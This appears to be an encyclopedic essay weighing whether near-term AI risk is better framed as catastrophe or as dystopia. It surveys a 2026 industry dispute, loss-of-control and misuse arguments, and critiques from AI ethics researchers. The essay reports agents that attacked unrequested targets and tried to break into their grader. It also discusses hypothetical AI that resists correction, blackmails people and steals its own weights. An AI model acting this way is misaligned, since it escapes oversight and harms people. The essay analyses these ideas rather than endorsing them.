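# Whether catastrophe or dystopia is the right way to frame near-term AI risk

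## What the choice between catastrophe and dystopia means

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which outcomes to fear. Some expect a catastrophe, meaning mass death or AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Others expect a dystopia, in which humanity survives but lives badly, with surveillance, unaccountable power, war and exploitation. Many of them think talk of extinction obscures these dangers. A third group thinks preventing one outcome can bring about the other, and looks for a way to avoid both. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about framing, which includes which risks to put first, whom to hold responsible and what kind of remedy to seek.

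### The dispute of September 2026

For years the debate was mostly among specialists, but it reached the general public early in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had researched how to train AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for a few months at Anthropic. He wrote on the social network X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping what was at stake, and Anthropic's staff of understanding it well but racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

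Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people who had stayed agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. By 10 September, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views and a senior Pentagon official had rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

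News reports soon disagreed about whose estimate the 10% was. Financial News, in *More Than a 10% Chance Humanity Will Be Extinct Within 10 Years* (2026), attributed it to the researcher who had resigned, but it is Hubinger's. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes Hubinger's post at length, including the first-person sentence "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also attributes the estimate to Hubinger. Coxon's best-known sentence reported that those who build AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and it gave no percentage. Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought that belief absurd, allowed in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon was well placed to report it.

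On Saturday 12 September, a few days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to break into the grader that scored their performance.

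Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators take enough time to confirm that they have, without halting development. He proposed that evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in evaluators, without waiting for its rivals.

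The heads of the other companies split over the call (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should handle its own safety and already had the incentive to, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough and no new law was needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

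Other critics rejected the whole conversation, some of them before Amodei published. Marcus wrote on 10 September that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse while AI was already doing harm. A day later the journalist Reed Albergotti warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that people who simply believe the extinction forecasts will miss economic and social upheaval. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), appeared after the call to slow down. Dave Karpf then discussed who should have the power to set the pace in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). On 1 October the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that the extinction claims were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture",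 meaning that an industry was bending the rules to its own advantage.

Much of this is a distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. It is easily confused with a claim about motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander answered the charge that companies spread fear on purpose by pointing out that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but it does not address Seymour's argument. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they wrote, and thinks the talk distracts people all the same. A sincere warning can draw attention away from other problems, and finding out whether this one has would take evidence about attention, money and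 laws.

Two research communities are behind the exchange. The AI safety community works mainly on failures of highly capable systems and the deliberate use of those systems to do harm. The blogger Sean Goedecke recalls in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that this community's worry about extinction goes back to the mid-2000s and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, well before anyone had a product to advertise. The AI ethics community works mainly on injustice and harm from systems already in use, and Gebru is among its best-known members.

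The two names describe where people put their effort and are only a rough guide to their opinions. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the power of technology companies. According to the institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf accepts that some AI safety concerns are real, calls the extinction claims unsubstantiated, and refers people to the standards and methods of the existing field of risk assessment. Newport, who is as hard to place, doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but still wants companies to stop building agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on their actions.

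### Where the two words overlap

A catastrophe is sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control over AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A dystopia is a society that survives but is oppressive.

People use "dystopia" for two different things. Some mean present harms, such as hiring or lending software that puts particular people at a disadvantage, or the use of AI in some US prisons to monitor inmates' calls. Others mean a future of total control, in which a government or a small group watches everyone and nobody can organise against it. Anyone can check a claim about present harms against the record, but a claim about total control is a forecast. The remedies also differ, because courts, regulators and elections can do something about an unfair lending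 system, while a regime of total control would presumably have abolished or disabled them.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord divide outcomes differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) follows them in using a scale that starts with harms to individuals and localities. The next level is catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. This is narrower than the ordinary use of "catastrophic", which also covers irreversible disasters. The Black Death belongs at this level, and the paper also places here surveillance that allows authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. The highest level is existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The three AI outcomes that qualify are human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a stable totalitarian regime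 that no one can remove.

So permanence, not the number of deaths, determines which risks are at the top of the scale. In Bostrom's grid of risks, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, the highest severity is "crushing", which likewise covers both death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life.

Catastrophe and dystopia therefore overlap. A tyranny with no way out is a dystopia, and by Bostrom and Ord's classification it is also an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it. A tyranny that people could overthrow after thirty years is a dystopia but not an existential catastrophe, though it may be a recoverable catastrophe if it is large enough. Biased lending software is not close to an existential catastrophe, and its critics seldom say that it is. The September dispute was narrower than the two words suggest. One side was concerned with sudden disaster or loss of control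 and the other with present harms, while both claimed permanent tyranny as part of their case.

People who fear catastrophe count dystopia as a form of it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei listed repression by autocratic states among the ways powerful AI might end in disaster, alongside AI seizing power and individuals making biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

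The overlap also affects how to read the percentages that circulated in September, which are similar in size but don't all estimate the same outcome. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction, as is the 10% to 20% that Axios reports from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Amodei's 25%, also in Axios, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include outcomes other than extinction. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could give that answer while expecting everyone to live. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, distinguished losing control from dying. He expected that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and wrote that most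 people *could* die if that happened.

### Two kinds of middle course

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is about keeping control of powerful technologies. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In its description of the book, the publisher contrasts the harms of unchecked openness with the threat of overbearing surveillance and asks whether we can "forge a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia".

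A path of this kind would be a set of policies that keeps both catastrophe and dystopia unlikely, if such policies exist. If anyone is allowed to have a tool that helps design a pathogen, somebody may use it. But a state that watches everyone closely enough to rule that out has built much of what a tyrant would need.

A middle course between views, by contrast, combines the concerns of those who fear catastrophe with the concerns of those who stress social and political harm. Grey and Segerie take such a position when they put biased hiring and human extinction on a single scale of severity and argue that present trends could grow into the worst outcomes. Someone can accept their whole argument without knowing which policies to adopt.

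Which view of the risk is right and whether a safe course exists are separate questions, and a good answer to one can leave the other open. Someone may think both fears are well founded and conclude that no policy avoids both outcomes. Someone else may reject compromise between the two camps and still look for a course between the outcomes. Amodei is close to this. His case for slowing down puts loss of control first, yet he describes Anthropic's whole strategy as a "middle way", because not building AI may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers and building it too fast is reckless. Karpf objects that the person setting this course heads a company that is winning the race, but does not address whether the course is wise. Someone who thinks the extinction scenarios are fantasy will see no dilemma, because they believe in only one of the two dangers.

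### What "near-term" used to mean

Researchers once sorted the risks of AI by time. "Near-term" risks came from existing systems and their immediate successors: discrimination, loss of privacy, and errors in software that makes decisions about people. "Long-term" risks came from superintelligence, which most people thought was decades away, if it was coming at all. Each label referred to both a date and a type of technology, which was convenient while the two went together. The labels also divided the work between two communities, with ethics researchers studying near-term risks and safety researchers studying long-term ones. The old usage survives. Alexander's examples of "near-term harms" are plagiarism and water use.

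The forecasts of 2026 do not fit it. Hubinger's estimate is for the next ten years, Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade, and Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also explained why his view of timing had changed. Proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and there was not much to learn from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models can act coherently and that there is now much to learn from them.

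The short forecasts may still be wrong. They come largely from people who work at two companies or recently did, and broader surveys don't support their dates. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. The numbers are similar, but Nolan gives no deadline for the survey estimates. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance at some point in the future and still find a 10% chance by 2036 far-fetched.

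The old division between near-term and long-term risks still doesn't work, because it relied on everyone agreeing that the extreme risks were far off. Once a substantial number of people in the field say otherwise, a sceptic has to dispute what will happen in the next ten years and can't leave the matter to a later generation. A surveillance system that a government installs next year also fits both labels, since it may still be running in fifty years. "Near-term" is more useful as the name of a period, from now to about ten years ahead, which can include both a biased lending system and a botnet run by rogue agents.

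## The case that catastrophe should come first

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that more than 100 professors also signed. The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI would kill people. It also doesn't rank extinction above the other harms of AI, so people who want catastrophe to come first need a further argument.

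People who argue that catastrophe should come first don't all make the same case. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, is unsure how likely a catastrophe is but thinks even a small chance is too much. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are close to certain of catastrophe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and knowledge would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments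 act soon and aggressively. Bengio's argument does not depend on a figure that high.

### Loss of control

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that human intelligence is not a natural stopping point for AI. MIRI points out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. Recursive self-improvement could further widen the gap between machines and people.

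Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" something only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and changes its plan when an opponent interferes. Companies are trying to sell systems that can finish long, complicated tasks, and such systems have to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way. MIRI holds that this ability is essentially the same thing as pursuing goals, so a company can't build a system with one but not the other.

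Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well. They don't write down its goals, and nobody can look at the weights and tell what the system will aim at in a new situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the danger with the book's comparison to evolution. Early humans who liked sweet food got more energy and survived more often, but their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and supplies no energy. Similarly, once it had more power over its surroundings, an AI system rewarded in training for people's approval might find that drugging people gets more approval than helping them.

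Almost any goal is easier for an AI system to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches it off. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction even without malice, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system much more capable than people would win the resulting conflict, perhaps by paying or blackmailing people at first, then by taking over infrastructure and building its own machines. Their book is about a sudden defeat, though people might also lose control slowly, without any seizure of power.

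In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and present its conclusion as following under certain assumptions. Critics dispute these assumptions. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and change course, and no companies that had to sell a useful product and obey the law. He also thinks near-future AI systems might help with alignment research while being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first strong one, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars.

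Much depends on whether there is a sharp break between AI that people can safely study and AI that can kill them. If abilities grow gradually, developers can find a fault in one generation and correct it in the next, but a sudden jump could make the first serious failure impossible to recover from. Kraus finds that the book never makes clear why its authors expect such a clean break, which is a large gap in a case for near-certainty. The gap is a smaller problem for Bengio, whose argument only requires the break to be possible. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* rightly calls this "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". The answer depends on how far the system's goals differ from ours, how much smarter it is and how easily it can destroy things.

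### Misuse

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks can still kill a great many people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recalls the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800, but the cult lacked the means to achieve its larger aim.

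AI could help more people make a new pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to do it, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude. The materials are also getting easier to obtain. The price of made-to-order genes has halved roughly every 15 months, and benchtop machines could let buyers avoid the screening of orders. Once released, a pathogen can spread without further help. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its discovery.

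A single attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the danger grows with the number of people who could attack, even when almost all of them are harmless. A single careless group is also enough, because one laboratory can publish a biology model that nine others consider too dangerous to release.

How much AI helps with the practical work is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system for designing medicines and rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. But these were only designs, and somebody would still have had to make the chemicals and spread them. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to end the world, but its attack killed 13 people, which suggests that these steps are hard.

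Attacks on infrastructure don't require a laboratory, because electricity, banking and supply chains depend on computers. Bengio argues that an AI with internet access and strong hacking skills could do a lot of damage, especially by coordinating many attacks at once. In the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. His example was a series of attacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly working for the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude Code.

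Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, considers misuse a more basic problem than rogue AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects science to find some eventually and superintelligence to make that happen sooner. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he adds that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a disaster in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Bengio agrees in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that solving the control problem wouldn't be enough, because we would still lack the political institutions to stop people from abusing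 such power.

### Competition

A company that spends an extra six months testing a model loses customers and its lead, while everyone shares the benefit of the added safety. If it expects a rival to release a similar model anyway, the delay may seem to achieve nothing. Every company can reason like this, including those that would gladly slow down if the others did. Jacob Coxon gave much the same account of Anthropic's staff in September 2026. MIRI concludes that cautious developers can't make the world safe by stopping, because the incautious ones will carry on.

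Governments can get into the same position, because being slow could mean losing a war. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine two hostile states that use millions of drones to defend their borders. Leaders who want to look tough give the drones stricter rules. One small violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which breaks the other side's rules and sets off another. The drones follow their orders throughout, but calling off the attacks is difficult in practice and looks weak at home, so the war spreads until almost everybody is dead.

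Elsewhere, competition mostly makes the other two routes more likely, by shortening the time for testing and putting powerful systems in more hands. Yudkowsky and Soares think the competitors are also wrong about what they would gain by winning. They think the first to build a superintelligence couldn't control it as they could an ordinary weapon, and would die along with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have no reason to race, and an international halt would be much easier to agree on. But a government that thinks it can control the system still has a reason to race, so the argument only helps if it persuades all the leading competitors.

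### Bengio's calculation

When people give a single probability of catastrophe, their answers reflect little more than their mood. In 2023, Bengio proposed that they make four smaller estimates instead, all assuming that society makes no relevant structural change to its regulation. He calls an AI system superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
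- PB is the probability, if A is true, that someone on Earth will deliberately tell such a system to achieve something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- PC is the probability, if A is true, that someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself or with harmful subgoals of its own.
- PD is the probability, if A happens and then B or C happens, that existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

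B is misuse and C is loss of control. Competition has no term of its own, though it could raise any of the first three. The probability of catastrophe is then approximately

P = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The chance that neither B nor C happens is (1 − PB)(1 − PC), so the chance that at least one happens is one minus that product. Suppose, purely for illustration, that PA is 0.5, PB is 0.5, PC is 0.2 and PD is 0.8. The chance of neither B nor C is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of at least one is 0.6. Defences fail with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%.

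If PD rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and the other values stay the same, the probability that defences fail drops from 0.2 to 0.02, and P falls tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.006. Halving the chance of deliberate misuse instead would only lower P to 0.04. Two people could therefore agree about the future of AI and the likelihood of misuse, yet differ tenfold in their estimates of the danger, because one has more faith in vaccines, network security and police work.

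A PD of 0.98 is harder to achieve than it looks, because it covers everything that people or machines might try. If defences stop any single attempt 98% of the time and there are ten independent attempts, the chance of stopping all ten is about 82%, close to the figure in the first example. Uncertainty also raises P. Bengio recommends averaging P over the values people find plausible. Someone who is 90% sure that PD is 0.98, but sees a 10% chance that it is only 0.2, should put P at about 0.03, five times the figure for a PD of 0.98 alone.

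Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) treats misuse and loss of control as independent, which they probably aren't. The assumption makes little difference, because with the illustrative values P stays between 0.05 and 0.07 however closely the two are linked.

Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by nearly the same factor. If all users are equally likely to cause a disaster and act independently, the 0.6 in the example shrinks to about 0.0009 and P to less than one in 10,000. Assuming equal likelihood understates the risk from the few who keep their access. They would also hold a great deal of power over everyone else, a danger the formula leaves out.

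The formula also shows how demanding MIRI's position is. A product of three probabilities can exceed 0.9 only if each of them does, so reaching MIRI's figure by this method requires being at least 90% sure that superhuman AI is coming, that someone will misuse it or lose control of it, and that defences will fail. MIRI sets no ten-year limit, which makes the first condition easier to accept. Bengio also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, so his P isn't a probability of extinction.

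### Why a small probability might be enough

Most risks don't get priority at a probability of 6%, let alone 0.6%. Those who want catastrophe to come first argue that an AI catastrophe is different because nobody could undo it. Societies usually learn safety from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and the next plane is safer. MIRI objects to relying on this process for superintelligence because the first accident might leave nobody alive to investigate it.

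The case also depends on how many people could die. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.6% chance of everyone dying amounts to roughly 50 million deaths on average, not counting anyone who would have been born later. The case can therefore hold even if the probability is low. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), Bengio said that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

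Waiting for clear signs of danger may not work, because laws and treaties take years and AI may become dangerous sooner. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that Bengio expects major risks could arrive in five to ten years and doesn't want to wait until the end of that window to prepare. MIRI adds that switching AI off will cost more as the economy comes to depend on it, and that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. This argument is about timing, unlike the one about irreversibility, and it would be weaker if smaller accidents were likely to give a warning first. Kraus thinks they might, since job losses, terrorism and other visible disruption could alarm the public well before a superintelligence exists.

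The reasoning fails if the probability is arbitrary. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction still comes to 8,300 deaths on average, and anyone can think up a disaster and assign it those odds. Someone could as easily claim a one-in-a-million chance that halting AI will cause extinction by depriving us of a cure for some future plague, so invented probabilities can justify either halting AI or continuing it.

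Past predictions are a reason to be careful. In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can eventually be right. Bengio's answer is to separate "unlikely" from "uncertain". He argues that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to investigate them. That is a convincing case for research, testing and cheap precautions such as checking who orders synthetic DNA. It doesn't justify precautions at any cost, because a figure that changes tenfold with one assumption about defences is too uncertain to support them.

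A harmful remedy would also undermine the case for putting catastrophe first. Suppose a global ban on advanced AI, enforced by pervasive surveillance, cut the chance of extinction from 6% to 3% but created a 4% chance of permanent tyranny. Such a tyranny would also be irreversible and affect everyone, so irreversibility and the number of people affected would no longer settle the choice. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt in which authorities would track the relevant computer hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Critch and Tsimerman observe that preventing mass death requires somebody to have the power to prevent it, and leave open who that should be.

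In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio lists concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk, alongside chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AI. He also argues in his FAQ that an authoritarian government would handle AI badly because it has few checks on its mistakes and could convince itself that its own leaders would be safe. If he is right, democracy helps prevent catastrophe, so trying to prevent catastrophe by means that destroyed democracy would be self-defeating.

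### The objection that the scenarios are vague

Readers who ask how AI would kill everyone are often dissatisfied with the answer, even some who start out sympathetic. One, in *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, hoped for a clear explanation from the founder of the field but found the book vague and its argument "completely abstract". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the authors don't fully explain some of their premises.

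Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy to chess. Predicting which moves Stockfish will play against a human grandmaster is a "hard call", because anyone who could do it would play as well as Stockfish, but predicting that Stockfish will win is an "easy call". Nielsen makes the related point that any route to disaster people can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. People who can think of a plausible method also have good reason not to publish it.

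The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who infers that AI is safe because nobody can name the weapon it would use, but it is much weaker as positive evidence of danger. We are confident that Stockfish would win because we know the rules, know that it is playing against us, and have seen computers beat people many thousands of times. None of that holds for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. The sides in chess also start equal. A decent amateur can beat an engine that starts without its queen, and humanity would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence, and notes how tightly physics constrains processes such as energy production. The analogy therefore can't show that AI would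 become an opponent, or that its advantage in skill would outweigh our advantage in resources.

A more detailed scenario also helps the defenders. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus treats each step as a chance to stop Sable, through better security at AI companies, stricter controls at laboratories, and cheap AI models that monitor the powerful ones. In Bengio's terms, every obstacle that people can identify and build raises PD.

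Kraus also found it implausible that a system as capable as Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, would arrive in a world with no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By then the heads of the largest AI companies had been arguing in public for two months about whether to slow down. The world was more alert than the one in the story, as Kraus had expected, but the leading developers still had no agreed way to align much stronger systems.

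The complaint about vagueness mostly doesn't apply to misuse and competition. Someone can describe a manufactured pandemic or an automated war step by step without guessing at the plans of a superior mind, and other people can check whether each step is feasible. The chess reply matters mainly for loss of control, which is also the route MIRI bases nearly all of its confidence on.

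## The case that the main harms are social and political

People who think the main dangers of AI are social and political often make three claims together: that extinction by AI is improbable or too ill-defined to estimate, that harms already happening deserve attention first, and that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. Critics often move from one claim to the next without separating them, but each can be true while the other two are false.

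Whether AI might kill everyone is a separate question from whether companies profit from the warning and whether present harms should come first. If the danger is real, companies could still profit from warning about it, just as a firm that sells burglar alarms profits from real burglaries. Present harms could also still come first, if governments know how to reduce them and have no idea how to control a superintelligence. If extinction is a fantasy, it doesn't follow that biased software matters much, or that anyone makes money from the fantasy.

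Some critics accept only part of this case. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that an extinction warning can also advertise an extraordinarily powerful product, though an accurate warning could do the same. Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 and stresses present harms, yet he defended Jacob Coxon against people who had lied about Coxon's career and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

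### Improbable or ill-defined

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. It appeared in the magazine Noema in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Species wipe out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing the environment, and the more intelligent species doesn't always win. Spreading plants, for example, probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period. The article argues that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, and that it can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it weapons. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needed people and keep them alive. To do without them, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations,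 and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

Some of the essay's assumptions about AI are now out of date. The models of 2023 invented facts and failed at some logical inferences, so the authors granted only "for the sake of argument" that AI might become generally superhuman. Three years later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer checked every step. Models still invent facts, but weak reasoning is no longer a good reason to think superintelligence is remote. The authors also discussed rogue AI almost entirely as something that would require superintelligence. But the models behind the Hugging Face incident, which Ara (2026) dates to July, acted on their own although they fell well short of superintelligence. Critics dispute that description. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst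 AI Doomerism*, recommend an article arguing that the models never "escaped containment".

Richards and colleagues' assumption about other researchers has also held up poorly. They suspected that most of their peers would refuse to stop AI research or put it under nuclear-style controls, and inferred that these peers didn't really believe in the danger. But by September 2026, several company heads wanted a slowdown, and Bengio wanted nuclear-style guardrails.

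The argument that AI physically depends on people has lasted better, since people still dig the metals and build the power stations. The authors remarked that data centres do not build themselves, and the American public has begun to debate their construction. Fortune (2026) cites three independent trackers that found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and a later Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices. So people do have a chance to check AI's growth at this point, although they are using it for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

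An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but not necessarily to leave them free, just as farmers depend on their cattle and still control them. The argument therefore does little to rule out a permanent loss of control. It also doesn't cover misuse, and Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of ordinary AI could cause "massive death". Their essay makes a good case that a rogue AI is unlikely to exterminate humanity soon, but it leaves much of the case for fearing catastrophe unanswered.

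Other critics think the forecasts are too vague to assess. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "all over the map". Some people mean AI as capable as a human being, others mean AI that does economically useful thinking, and others mean a new form of superintelligent life. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 could be right on one definition and wrong on another. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that extinction is improbable, because a critic who thinks "superintelligence" has no clear meaning can't call its arrival unlikely either.

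Richard Seymour makes a more precise objection in his Jacobin essay, arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says researchers attribute goals to it because that helps them predict its output, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation. Seymour is right that this is a slip, but the danger may not depend on whether the goals are real. The chess engine Stockfish has no inner life either, and it still protects its queen when that helps it win. The important question is whether AI systems behave as if they were protecting themselves, which researchers can test without settling what a goal is.

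### Harms that are already happening

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked Gebru how AI had come to dominate the news, and she recalled a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk. She had asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that standard, any harm that would not kill everyone ranks lower, however many people it hurts, and this includes nearly all the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

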